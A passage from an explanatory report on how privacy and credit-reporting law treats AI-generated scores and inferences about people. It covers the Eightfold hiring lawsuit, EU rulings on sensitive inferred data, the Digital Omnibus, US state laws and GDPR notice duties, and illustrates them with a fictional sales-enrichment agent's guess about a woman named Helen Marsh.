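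Damages under the Act are $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, plus punitive damages. A hypothetical class of 100,000 applicants with one violation each could claim $10 million to $100 million before punitive damages. The plaintiffs also sue under a similar California law, but its minimum of $10,000 a person doesn't apply in class actions.

### Eightfold's reply

Eightfold denies that it secretly gathers information about applicants. Its spokesman Kurt Foeller told Reuters that its systems use only what candidates provide or employers share. "We do not scrape social media and the like," he said (Jacobs, *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*).

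This is hard to reconcile with Eightfold's marketing material, quoted by the plaintiffs, which advertises insights from public sources, including LinkedIn and GitHub. Both could be true if the company trains its models on public profiles but scores each applicant only on what she and the employer supply. The distinction could matter a great deal in court. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that enforces the Act, advised that collecting data to train a scoring algorithm could itself count as assembling or evaluating information. The Trump administration rescinded that advice in May 2025, as FindLaw notes, so the plaintiffs can still cite its reasoning but can no longer rely on it as official guidance.

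Eightfold's main legal argument is that it only makes software. In April 2026, it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act doesn't apply to programs that analyse information from applicants for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In another brief in July, it said that it doesn't compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

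TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* defends the company by comparing it to a database software vendor, which doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in its product. The comparison works if the employer gathers the information and runs the analysis, but less well if Eightfold ranks PayPal's applicants using what it learned from other companies' hiring, because a database doesn't evaluate the people in it.

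A 2015 ruling by a federal court in California may also help Eightfold. The case concerned a LinkedIn feature that showed a recruiter which people in his network had once worked at the same company as an applicant. The judge held that these "reference searches" were not consumer reports, according to the law firm Mintz (2015). But the feature suggested people who might know the applicant, whereas a Match Score rates the applicant herself. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) raises another possible defence, an exemption for information that comes solely from a company's own dealings with the consumer.

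The court cancelled a hearing planned for August and said it would decide from the written arguments. As of October 2026, it had not ruled on whether the case can proceed. A ruling for the plaintiffs at this stage would establish only that their allegations, if true, could violate the Act.

### One score, many employers

In an article summarised by CNews, Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, argues that an algorithm shared by employers repeats its earlier decisions, so a person it rejects is in effect blacklisted. Employers also made mistakes about applicants before they used software, but different employers made different mistakes.

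Suppose each of ten employers has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million (0.3^10). If all ten make the same decision because they rely on the same score, the chance is 30%.

Real employers using Eightfold probably fall somewhere in between. The company says its score measures the fit between a candidate and a particular job, so the same person can score well for one job and badly for another. But an error in the candidate's underlying profile would affect all of these scores. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it in their later applications, which would make such an error last longer. Nobody outside the company can yet say how often this happens.

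### When producing a score counts as a decision

In December 2023, the EU's highest court rejected a version of the defence that a company only sells scores and its customers make the decisions. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sends it to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and explained the method in general terms, but said that the details were a trade secret.

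The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA had argued that only the lender made a decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

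Its main reason was that people would otherwise be left unprotected, because the lender could say that a human had made the decision and the agency could say that it had decided nothing. The lender also couldn't explain the score to the applicant, because only the agency knew how the score had been calculated.

The ruling doesn't ban scores. The GDPR allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with proper safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The court left German judges to decide whether German law gave SCHUFA a valid basis.

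The ruling applies only when the effect on the person is significant, so Marsh's "likely to buy" score is outside it, even if the salespeople always follow the score. The court also set no percentage for how heavily a customer must rely on a score. A recruiter in Europe who rejects everyone with a score under 2 is relying on it strongly, while one who reads every application and uses the score to settle ties probably isn't. Many customers will be somewhere between, and the supplier may not know how heavily each one relies on the score.

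### Debt collectors' lists

A ranking can help debt collectors decide whom to pursue first and send fewer wasted letters. According to Alex Chen's *AI Profiling Builds Scores From 150+ Data Points* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority warned on October 31, 2026, that collection agencies were using AI to rank people by postcode, credit history and payment behaviour. No human reviewed the results, and the authority considered the practice potentially discriminatory. Chen's short account, published on a small news site, doesn't give the number of agencies or people affected or describe a case in which the ranking was wrong.

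Credit history and payment behaviour are about the person herself, provided that the agency has matched them correctly, but a postcode gives information only about her neighbours. Suppose that 70% of debtors in one area pay after the first letter, and 40% in another. An agency that ranks by area will pursue everyone in the second area harder, including the 40% who would have paid after a letter. If the areas also differ in ethnic make-up, the agency will on average pursue one ethnic group harder than another, even though its data doesn't include ethnicity.

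A person at the top of the list may face more calls, added costs and an earlier court claim. These are serious consequences of a guess for somebody who was about to pay or who owes nothing. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the legal question would be how much the ranking affects the person. A ranking that only sets the order in which an agency posts its letters may not have a significant effect, but one that determines who is taken to court very likely does.

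### How worried to be

One view is that most business uses of stored guesses are trivial and easy to undo. Marsh may receive twenty sales emails because of her record and be harmed by none of them. Companies also lose money from many of their own mistakes, since a salesperson who calls the wrong people earns less. On this view, regulators should be strict about decisions on jobs, loans and debts and leave sales alone. The Fair Credit Reporting Act largely works this way, because its definition of a consumer report depends on what the information is for.

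The opposing view is that the guess spreads beyond the sales department. The payroll company may have accepted "recently on maternity leave" because it only wanted a conversation opener, and a 25% chance of being right seemed good enough for that. If the company later advertises for a payroll manager and searches its customer database for candidates, the recruiter will see the same words beside Marsh's name, unable to tell that nobody checked them to the standard a hiring decision needs. The Act might apply once the information is used for a new purpose, but only if an outside agency supplied it and somebody notices the change.

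The reasoning for this second view is stronger than the evidence. None of the cases above involves a guess that was stored in a sales record and later used to reject a job applicant. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold reuses applicants' data, but for more hiring, which was already a serious use. Some businesses keep the two kinds of use apart. Experian's self-service website, which got so many voters' ages wrong, was separate from the reports the company sells to lenders.

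Even so, a very small rate of reuse would be enough to hurt people. The research agent described earlier would store nearly 67,000 false statements if a company ran it on 10,000 leads. If only 0.1% of those affected a decision about somebody's job, credit or debts, that would be about 67 false statements. A recruiter could catch many such errors by asking the applicant.

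## When a guess counts as sensitive data in law

European law allows companies to guess a good deal about people. In October 2026 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, published guidance on working out a person's work email address from their name and employer. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a company may do this for business marketing on the basis of its "legitimate interests" if, among other conditions, it has a genuine reason to contact the person. Legitimate interests is one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data, and the one sales teams usually rely on. The company weighs its interest against the person's and may go ahead if the person's does not outweigh its own.

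For some kinds of information, that weighing is not enough. The payroll company can probably store Helen Marsh's job title on that basis. But if "recently on maternity leave" counts as health data, the company needs a much stronger justification and would probably struggle to find one.

### The list and the ban

Article 9 of the GDPR sets out what the law calls "special categories" of data:

- racial or ethnic origin
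- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership
- genetic data
- biometric data, such as a face scan, used to identify somebody
- health
- sex life or sexual orientation

Organisations may not use data in these categories unless one of ten exceptions applies. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* notes that this rule is difficult to apply because ordinary data can indirectly reveal information in these categories.

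The GDPR's list of special categories omits income, debts, age, gender and family situation. "Has a young child" is therefore not special category data, although many people consider it more private than union membership, which is on the list. "Recently on maternity leave" conveys almost the same thing, but it also implies a recent pregnancy. It may therefore count as health data, which the GDPR defines to include a person's past health. In a similar case in 2003, under an older law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a web page contained health data because it mentioned that a woman had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds.

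### Three rulings on indirect clues

In Lithuania, people who ran publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The head of one such body, known in the case as OT, refused to file his. A reader who learns that a man's partner is called Jonas can infer the man's sexual orientation, even though the name does not state it directly.

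In August 2022 the Court of Justice decided that publishing the name was processing special category data. The court read "reveal" to include information that emerges after "an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing", as quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* takes this to mean that the ban covers any personal data liable to reveal a listed trait indirectly.

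The court rejected a plausible narrower reading of Article 9. The article speaks of data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions but of data "concerning" health or sex life, and "concerning" could require a closer connection than a partner's name provides. According to the law firm Wiggin, the court found that this reading would protect some categories better than others and would not fit the rest of the GDPR. The judges also weighed people's privacy against the need to fight corruption and, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, found that putting most of the declared details online did not strike a proper balance.

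Nobody in OT's case had to have drawn the conclusion. It was enough that somebody could.

*Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, decided in July 2023, concerned Meta's practice of recording what Facebook users did on other websites and apps and linking it to their accounts. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had ordered Meta to stop doing this without users' consent. Some of the sites were dating services or belonged to political parties. The court held that collecting and linking such data falls under Article 9 if it can reveal a sensitive fact about the user or somebody else.

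The judgment adds that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain sensitive information. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, a single sensitive item brings the whole batch under the ban. An enrichment agent that downloads twenty web pages about Marsh to find her job title is collecting a batch of this kind.

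In *Lindenapotheke* (October 2024), one German pharmacist sued another for unfair competition. The defendant sold medicines through Amazon, and the plaintiff argued that he needed his customers' explicit consent to handle their orders. The orders contained names, delivery addresses and the non-prescription products bought.

Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general who advised the court in the case, thought that these were not health data because any conclusion about the customer's health would be hypothetical. Somebody who orders hay-fever tablets may have hay fever, but she may also be buying them for her husband or to stock the cupboard. The judges disagreed. They held that an order links a medicine and its uses to an identifiable person, and that this is enough to make it health data even if there is only some probability that the medicine is for the customer.

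National courts have reasoned the same way. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* reports that in 2025 a Norwegian appeal court upheld a fine against the gay dating app Grindr. The court confirmed that the mere fact that somebody uses the app is special category data, even though a few users may be straight.

### The Austrian Post case

In all these cases, the sensitive information could be inferred from something the person had done, such as naming a partner or ordering tablets. By contrast, Austrian Post, the national postal company, attributed political sympathies to people who had never expressed any.

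From 2017 the company, which also sold addresses for advertising, estimated how likely people were to be interested in each political party's advertising. An algorithm sorted the population into groups by social and demographic details, and the company assigned each person their group's "affinity" without asking them. One man discovered that the company had recorded him as having a high affinity with a particular party. He had not consented to this, found the association insulting, and said he felt exposed. He asked the courts to stop the processing and award him €1,000.

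Suppose 40% of the older men in a district support a party, compared with 25% of the whole population. A mailing to those men is a good use of the party's money, and "high affinity" is a fair description of the group. But if the label is recorded as a fact about each man, it is wrong for 60% of them.

The Austrian courts held that once Austrian Post attached the number to a named man, it was making a claim about him, and that this claim was data on his political opinions. They did not accept that the number was only a marketing statistic, and they ordered the company to stop. The data protection authority had already fined Austrian Post €18 million in 2019, partly over the party data, and the company fought the fine in court for years.

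The man's claim for money went to the Court of Justice, which ruled in May 2023 that breaking the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. He had to show that he had suffered harm, though it did not have to be serious. This was harder to show because Austrian Post had not passed his label to anyone.

A language model does much the same when it falls back on population averages. The legal answer should be the same whether the result is called "AI" or "an algorithm".

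### Whether a false guess is covered

In ordinary English, a person can reveal only something true. If Marsh has never been pregnant, the entry in her record reveals nothing about her health in this sense, and a lawyer could argue that Article 9 does not cover it.

The *Meta* judgment rules this argument out in the EU, with good reason. A manager who passes over a woman because he believes she has just had a baby harms her whether or not he is right. The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would be pointless if inaccurate statements weren't personal data. If false guesses were exempt, a company could not know whether it could record a guess that Marsh had been pregnant until it found out whether she had been.

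An exemption would also favour the worst agents, since the less accurate their guesses, the fewer of them the law would cover.

### If everything reveals something

The court's critics object that almost any fact about a person reveals something in the special categories to somebody who knows enough. Surnames suggest ethnicity, though unreliably. An airline passenger who orders a kosher meal is probably Jewish. A wedding photographer's client list reveals the sexual orientation of everybody on it, just as OT's declaration would have done, and if all of this is special category data, the photographer needs a legal exception even to invoice his clients.

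If data count as sensitive whenever somebody could deduce a sensitive fact from them, the category is already broad. Language models would broaden it further, because they can deduce personal attributes from comments on other subjects, and each improvement in the models would make more existing data sensitive. A rule meant for medical files would eventually apply to an office phone list, and people would stop taking it seriously.

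Supporters of the wide reading can use the same facts. *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* notes that fairly mundane Facebook Likes were enough to infer people's sexual orientation, religion and politics. A rule that protected only what people openly declare would miss most modern profiling, which doesn't depend on such declarations.

One way to narrow the rule is to look at purpose. The photographer doesn't care about his clients' orientation, so his list would be ordinary data until somebody sorted it into gay and straight couples. The GDPR treats photographs somewhat similarly. Under its preamble, a photograph counts as biometric data only when somebody processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. But purposes are easy to deny. The payroll company never asked for anything about Marsh's health, only for something to open a conversation with. Purposes can also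 change after the data are recorded, as when a recruiter searches a sales database.

The other possible test, which was Szpunar's, is how likely the guess is to be right. A near-certain deduction would count as sensitive data, but a vague hint would not. This seems sensible for hay-fever tablets, but it works badly when a record presents a 25% chance as a certainty. It is also unclear whose estimate would decide. If a company relied on its agent's own ratings, and those were as high as AutoProfiler's, nearly all its guesses could count as sensitive. A company whose agent gave low ratings could claim that almost none of its guesses did.

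The dispute matters less for enrichment than its intensity suggests, because the hard cases involve clues that somebody might turn into a conclusion. An agent that writes "recently on maternity leave" has already drawn the conclusion, and no further deduction is needed to see that it concerns a pregnancy. The dispute matters more for vague hints and for what the agent collects along the way. If the "personal context" field contained "sings in the choir at St Anne's", the wide reading would treat it as data about religion, while a purpose test would not, at least until somebody used it to pick out churchgoers.

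Lawmakers can also avoid the argument by banning particular inferences. Estonia's Platform Work Act, which puts an EU directive into national law, bans ride-hailing and delivery platforms from inferring a worker's health, disability, religion, political views or union membership, according to ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers*. A platform may not infer a courier's religion from a route past a mosque, so nobody has to decide whether the route itself is special category data. The rule doesn't protect Marsh, though, because it covers only people who work through platforms.

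### The British test and the ICO's report on agents

Marsh works in Leeds, so her case would probably come under British law. The UK kept the text of the GDPR when it left the EU, but its courts don't have to follow EU rulings made since the end of 2020, including all three above. Guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, therefore carries more weight in her case than it would in France.

Under the ICO's guidance on special category data, an inference counts if the organisation can draw it with reasonable certainty. An educated guess does not count, even if it turns out to be right. But if the organisation sets out to infer something in a special category, or means to treat people differently because of the inference, it counts however uncertain it is.

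The table applies both approaches to some examples. The answers are the likely ones, since no court has ruled on most of these situations.

| Situation | EU court's approach | ICO's test |
|---|---|---|
| A shop keeps customers' surnames for its invoices | Arguable | No |
| The shop uses the surnames to pick out one ethnic group for an advert | Yes | Yes |
| An online pharmacy keeps an order for hay-fever tablets | Yes | Depends on how sure the inference is |
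| An agent notes a 25% chance that Marsh was on maternity leave, and nobody wanted or uses the note | Probably | Probably not |
| A salesperson opens an email to Marsh by mentioning the leave | Yes | Yes |

The ICO's test gives a sensible result for the shop. It is weakest on the fourth row, because an agent can make sensitive guesses that nobody intended and may save them before anyone has decided what to do with them.

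The ICO seems aware of this. Its January 2026 report, *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*, lists the "potential unintended use or inference of special category data" among the new risks from AI agents. It also warns that agents may process more personal information than their task needs, and that organisations may define the purpose too broadly so that an agent can handle open-ended work. The payroll company's request for "anything that might help to open a conversation" is an example of such a purpose.

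According to the report, poorly built systems increase the risk of harm, for example when they have no clear purpose or are connected to databases the task doesn't require. Organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy, so the payroll company could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It is less clear how responsibility divides between the company, the vendor and the model developer, which the report also lists as an issue. In data protection law the main duties fall on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to use the data. The payroll company decided to enrich its records, but the vendor may have decided which sources the agent reads.

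The ICO presents its report as early thinking about a developing technology. It planned to consult during 2026 on new guidance about profiling and automated decisions. The report doesn't change the test for inferences, so British law still doesn't deal clearly with guesses that are unintended and uncertain.

### Why the exceptions rarely help

A company that has recorded a sensitive guess needs one of the exceptions in Article 9. Legitimate interests are not among them, so the company's commercial reasons for filling in the field don't count at this stage.

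*Explicit consent* means that a person clearly agrees to a specific use of her data after being told what that use is. Marsh has never dealt with the payroll company, and ticking a box about "marketing communications" at a trade fair would not cover notes on her pregnancies. The company could write to ask whether it may record that she has probably had a baby, but a salesperson wouldn't send that email. If Marsh were willing to discuss it, the company could ask her directly whether she has had a baby and wouldn't need the guess.

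The exception for data that a person has *manifestly made public* applies only if she made the data public herself. It seems to fit an agent that reads the web better than the other exceptions do, but a parents' group wrote the newsletter that mentions Helen Marsh's leave. Under the *Meta* judgment, visiting a website does not make the visit public, and a click on "like" or "share" counts as public only if the user has deliberately chosen, for instance through her settings, to let an unlimited number of people see it.

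If Marsh had posted "Back at my desk after maternity leave!" on a profile open to everyone, the exception would probably cover that statement, and the entry would be a copy of what she said rather than a guess. The exception is a poor fit for real guesses, because a person who publishes clues has not published the conclusion someone else draws from them. For example, a woman who posts a photograph of her new pram has not stated publicly that she is pregnant.

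The Court of Justice read the exception narrowly in October 2024, in a case brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner. Schrems had mentioned at a public panel discussion that he is gay. The court held that even if this remark made his orientation public, it did not allow Meta to gather other data about his orientation from outside its platform and use them to choose his adverts.

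The remaining exceptions include medical care, legal claims, research, and duties under employment law. Marsh's employer can rely on the employment exception to record her maternity leave, because it has to give her the leave and the pay. A recruiter can't use that exception to screen candidates, and a software salesman has no employment duties towards her.

An exception lifts only the special ban. The company still needs one of the ordinary legal grounds, and the law still requires it to tell her where it got her data.

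### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has argued for more than a year about whether to change these rules. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has proposed the Digital Omnibus to amend several digital laws at once and make them simpler to follow.

A draft that leaked in November 2025 would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait. This would have overturned the reasoning in OT's case, because a partner's name reveals such a trait only indirectly. The draft's effect on a stored guess is harder to judge. Marsh's record contains an explicit statement that she was on maternity leave, but the company deduced this, and its lawyers would surely have argued that the draft exempted all deduced data.

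The Commission dropped the change before it published the proposal on 19 November. The next day Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The proposal contained a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), for sensitive data that end up in AI systems, models or the datasets behind them. A developer that has collected text from millions of web pages will also have collected information about some people's illnesses and beliefs, and can't easily find it all. The exception would let such data stay where removing them would take "disproportionate effort". Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary that favours lighter rules, supports the exception as a way to deal with sensitive data that turn up incidentally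 in training.

Critics of the exception object to when a company would have to justify using sensitive data. At present, it has to find a valid exception before it uses the data. Under the proposal, according to *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it*, it could argue afterwards that the data had become too difficult to remove. The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position in February 2026. According to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they asked for clarity about which incidental data the exception covers.

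The governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, then tightened the exception. In its *Assessment of the first draft*, the digital rights network EDRi says the Council's early compromise would require companies to take steps to avoid collecting sensitive data, remove any they find, and protect whatever they cannot remove without disproportionate effort. EDRi considers this stricter than the original but objects that sensitive data could still remain in AI systems.

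B9+ (2026), a group of business federations from eleven EU countries, protested in March that the governments in the Council seemed ready to drop another of the Commission's changes, a narrower definition of personal data. The federations considered it one of the main simplifications in the package.

The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The text keeps the current definition of personal data and adds a provision on when people remain identifiable after a code replaces their names. It also keeps the exception for AI, with added safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

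The two sides describe this text very differently. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that governments "clarified" the lawful ground for using personal data in AI training and kept safeguards. noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, calls the result "massive loopholes for AI" in *AI* (2026). According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, noyb argues that a new Article 88bis would presume that companies using or training AI have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data. Schrems says that even personalised advertising that is now unlawful without consent could become lawful if a company used AI for it.

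If he is right, an enrichment vendor could claim that guessing Marsh's age or buying intention is lawful because an AI system does it, though she could still object. That claim would not cover sensitive guesses, because a legitimate interest does not lift the ban in Article 9.

The new exception wouldn't help the payroll company much either. Deleting one entry from a field takes a few seconds, so the company could hardly claim that this takes disproportionate effort. The vendor might have a stronger case if traces of the newsletter were hard to remove from a model or a training set. But a duty to avoid collecting sensitive data would count against an agent that anyone can send to look for "personal context".

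None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council must both approve the changes, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. A draft report in the Parliament proposes stronger privacy protections and would roll back some of the measures meant to ease compliance, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. The Paypers reports that, according to noyb, most of the centre-right leans towards loosening the rules, the centre-left defends the present ones, and the far right increasingly opposes the proposals.

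On 24 November 2026, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin described the negotiations as still waiting for Parliament's position. Any new rules would come only after the negotiations, so at the start of December 2026 Article 9 keeps its old wording and the court's broad reading of it still applies.

### Sensitive guesses in American state law

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, and state laws differ. Several states address inferences more explicitly than the EU does.

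Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information that a company derives from non-health data, and its definition mentions inferences made by algorithms or machine learning. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that assigns shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on what they buy. The score is health data even though the purchases it is based on may be ordinary data. A company generally needs consent to collect such health data unless the data are necessary to provide something the consumer has asked for.

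The rules under Colorado's privacy act define a "sensitive data inference" as an inference that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate a person's ethnic origin, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship status. A list of the websites somebody visits may not be sensitive in itself, but it becomes sensitive when a company uses it to build a profile that indicates her sexual orientation. Because the test depends on use, it does not cover a wedding photographer who merely holds pictures that could reveal a couple's sexual orientation.

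Colorado lets companies make such inferences about adults without consent under four conditions. The purpose must be obvious to a reasonable person from the context. The company must delete the inference within 24 hours, must not share it, and must not use it for anything else. An enrichment agent fails the deletion condition because its purpose is to store the inference.

California's privacy act counts inferences as personal information when a company draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people who ask to see their data are entitled to these inferences, even if the company made them itself. California gives health data extra protection, mostly by letting people limit how a company uses it rather than by requiring consent first. Companies don't have to offer this limit if they handle the data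 for purposes other than inferring characteristics. An enrichment agent can hardly claim this exemption, because inferring characteristics is its purpose.

These laws have exemptions that matter for a sales database:

| | Washington | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers inferred health data | Yes | Yes, if used to indicate a health condition | Yes |
| Main protection | Consent | Consent, with a short-term exception | Right to see the data and limit their use |
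| Exempts information the person has lawfully made public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers people acting in their jobs | No | No | Yes |

Many American privacy laws exempt public information, and this exemption is wider than anything in Article 9. It leaves open whether an agent can combine several public facts into a conclusion that nobody has published and have that conclusion be exempt too. California's attorney general took the view that such a conclusion is not exempt just because the facts behind it were. Elsewhere, companies have more room to argue that these conclusions are exempt.

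The exemption for people acting in their jobs may matter even more. Most enrichment for business sales concerns people like Marsh, whom a company wants to reach because she is a head of payroll. In that role, she might have no protection under these laws in Washington and Colorado. One could argue that a woman on maternity leave or running a cake stall isn't acting in her job, and that the company searched her private life. That seems the better reading of this entry, but a company would certainly contest it.

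Some state laws are less explicit about guesses. Virginia's law protects data "revealing" a health *diagnosis*, among other things, which raises the same question that arose in European law about whether indirect clues count. In any case, a period of maternity leave is not a diagnosis.

### Applying the rules to Marsh's record

In the EU, the entry "recently on maternity leave" very probably falls under the ban in Article 9, because it implies a pregnancy, which concerns health. The chance that the entry is false doesn't exempt it, and the 25% probability doesn't seem to either, since the court has never set a minimum. After *Meta*, it also doesn't matter that the payroll company only wanted an icebreaker. Marsh hasn't consented and didn't write the newsletter, so the company should not have stored the entry.

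In Britain, whether the guess is special category data depends more on why it was made and how it is used. If the agent had produced it unasked and the company had deleted it unread, it might count as an educated guess under the ICO's test. But the company asked for personal details to tailor its approach to each person, and the salesperson who mentions the baby is treating Marsh differently because of the inference. By then, if not earlier, the guess is special category data in Britain too.

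The company could rewrite the entry as "has a young child". Fathers and adoptive parents also have young children, so the entry would no longer refer to pregnancy or fall under Article 9. The company could then rely on its legitimate interests, but it would have to explain why its interest in making small talk outweighs Marsh's interest in being left alone. Marsh might find the new wording just as intrusive.

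The other Helen Marsh is probably the one who took the leave and ran the cake stall. The newsletter describes her accurately, and the company has copied a detail about her health into a record with somebody else's email address. Article 9 gives her data the same protection, but the company doesn't know she exists, so it doesn't know it has any obligations to her.

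## Why the people profiled are not told

Helen Marsh could ask the payroll company to remove "recently on maternity leave" from her record if she knew the entry existed. Under European law, the company should tell her about the record without waiting for her to ask. It may well not, and an American company in its position would usually have no such duty.

### What Article 14 requires

The GDPR has one rule on notice for data that a company collects from the person herself (Article 13) and another for data that it gets in any other way (Article 14). According to the law's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a notice under Article 14 has to tell the person:

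- who the company is and how to contact it
- why it is using the data, and on what legal ground
- which categories of data it holds, and how long it will keep them
- who receives the data
- where the data came from, and whether the source was public
- that she can ask to see, correct or erase the data, object to their use, and complain to a regulator

The company has at most a month to notify the person. If it shares the data or uses them to contact the person before then, the notice is due by the first disclosure or message. For example, if a salesperson emails Marsh the day after the agent fills in her record, the notice is due with that email.

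The company also has to tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose. Before a recruiter searches the sales database for a payroll manager, for example, the company should write to the people whose records he will use, which would make the search much less convenient.

Even a complete notice might not reveal the guess. Article 14 requires the company to disclose the categories of data it holds, not the data themselves, so it could tell Marsh that it holds "professional details and information relevant to our conversations". If the company recognised the maternity leave as health data, it would have to list health as a category. But the entry is in a field called "personal context", and the company may not have noticed what it contains. Marsh would mainly learn from a notice that there is a record she can ask to see.

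### Guesses the company made itself

In a case about COVID-19 certificates, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) largely ruled out the argument that Article 14 covers only data a company obtained from someone else. A company might make that argument about "35–44" because its own agent produced it.

A government office in Budapest issued a certificate to a man known in the case as UC, who complained that the office had not properly explained how it used his data. The office relied on an exception to Article 14 for data that a law expressly requires an organisation to obtain. A Hungarian court ruled that the exception didn't cover the certificate's serial number and codes, because the office had generated them itself.

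The court's adviser, Medina (2024), disagreed in *Másdi*, reasoning that Articles 13 and 14 together cover every situation, so any data that don't come from the person fall under Article 14, whoever produced them. The judges reached the same result in November 2024, ruling that the exception includes data "generated by the controller itself" (quoted in DataGuidance's *CJEU publishes judgment on right to information*).

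The ruling widened an exception to Article 14, but Marsh can still rely on it because an exception can only apply to data that the article covers. The ruling concerned a serial number, not a guess about somebody's life, so applying it to such guesses is an analogy, though a close one.

The rules are different when a company watches a person. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-422/24* (2025) concerned ticket inspectors in Stockholm who filmed passengers with body cameras. The court held that the transport company collected the footage directly from the passengers, even though they did nothing to provide it, and therefore had to inform them immediately. The law firm E+H points out in *Cameras just became a transparency problem* that companies in this position can't use the exceptions in Article 14, which have often served as a "safety valve" for large-scale processing.

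By the same reasoning, a company that logs Marsh's visits to its own website probably has to inform her when it logs them. Her job title from a staff page and the agent's guess at her age would fall under Article 14, so a single record can require notice under both rules.

### The exception for disproportionate effort

A company doesn't have to notify people under Article 14 if they already have the information, if the law requires it to obtain the data, or if professional secrecy applies. It is also exempt if notifying them is impossible or would take "disproportionate effort". The EU text mentions archives, research and statistics, but doesn't limit the exception to them. A company that relies on this exception must protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information.

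The UK has rewritten this exception, and the current text, *Rights of the data subject*, no longer refers to archives and research alongside disproportionate effort. Whether the effort is disproportionate depends on factors including the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place.

The first two factors could have perverse results. A company that profiles ten million people has a better excuse for not telling them than one that profiles a hundred, although it may do far more harm. A company also has a better excuse when its data are old, although old data are more likely to be wrong.

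### Bisnode, Experian and KASPR

In March 2019 the Polish data protection authority fined Bisnode, a business-information company, about 943,000 zloty (€220,000). Bisnode had copied details of people who ran their own businesses from public registers and used them commercially. It emailed a notice to the people whose email addresses it had. For more than 6 million others, it only posted a notice on its website, where people who had never heard of Bisnode were unlikely to look.

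Bisnode argued that registered letters would cost about €8 million. The authority replied that the law didn't require registered post, and that the company had postal addresses and, for some people, telephone numbers. It ordered Bisnode to notify the people concerned. In December 2019 a Warsaw court upheld most of the decision, but not the duty to notify people who had since closed their businesses, because their addresses might be out of date. It also set aside the fine so that the authority could recalculate it.

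More than 12,000 of the roughly 90,000 people who received a notice objected to Bisnode's use of their data. If the other 6 million people had been notified and had objected at the same rate, Bisnode would have received about 800,000 more objections. The two groups may have differed, but the prospect of so many objections may be one reason a company would prefer not to notify people.

The outcome of the British case depended on notices that other companies had given. Experian's marketing business held data on nearly every adult in the UK and used it to predict people's characteristics. In October 2020 the ICO ordered Experian to notify these people directly. Experian appealed, arguing that most of them had already received a notice from the lender or website that first collected their data, with links leading to Experian's own explanation.

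A tribunal largely agreed with Experian in February 2023. It accepted the chain of links and saw little harm, observing that the worst likely result was a marketing leaflet that matched somebody's interests. But about 5.3 million people were in the database only because of public sources, such as the open version of the electoral register, and nobody had given them a notice. The tribunal found that Experian had broken the law in their case and replaced the ICO's order with a much narrower one. A higher tribunal rejected the ICO's appeal in April 2024, and Experian paid no fine.

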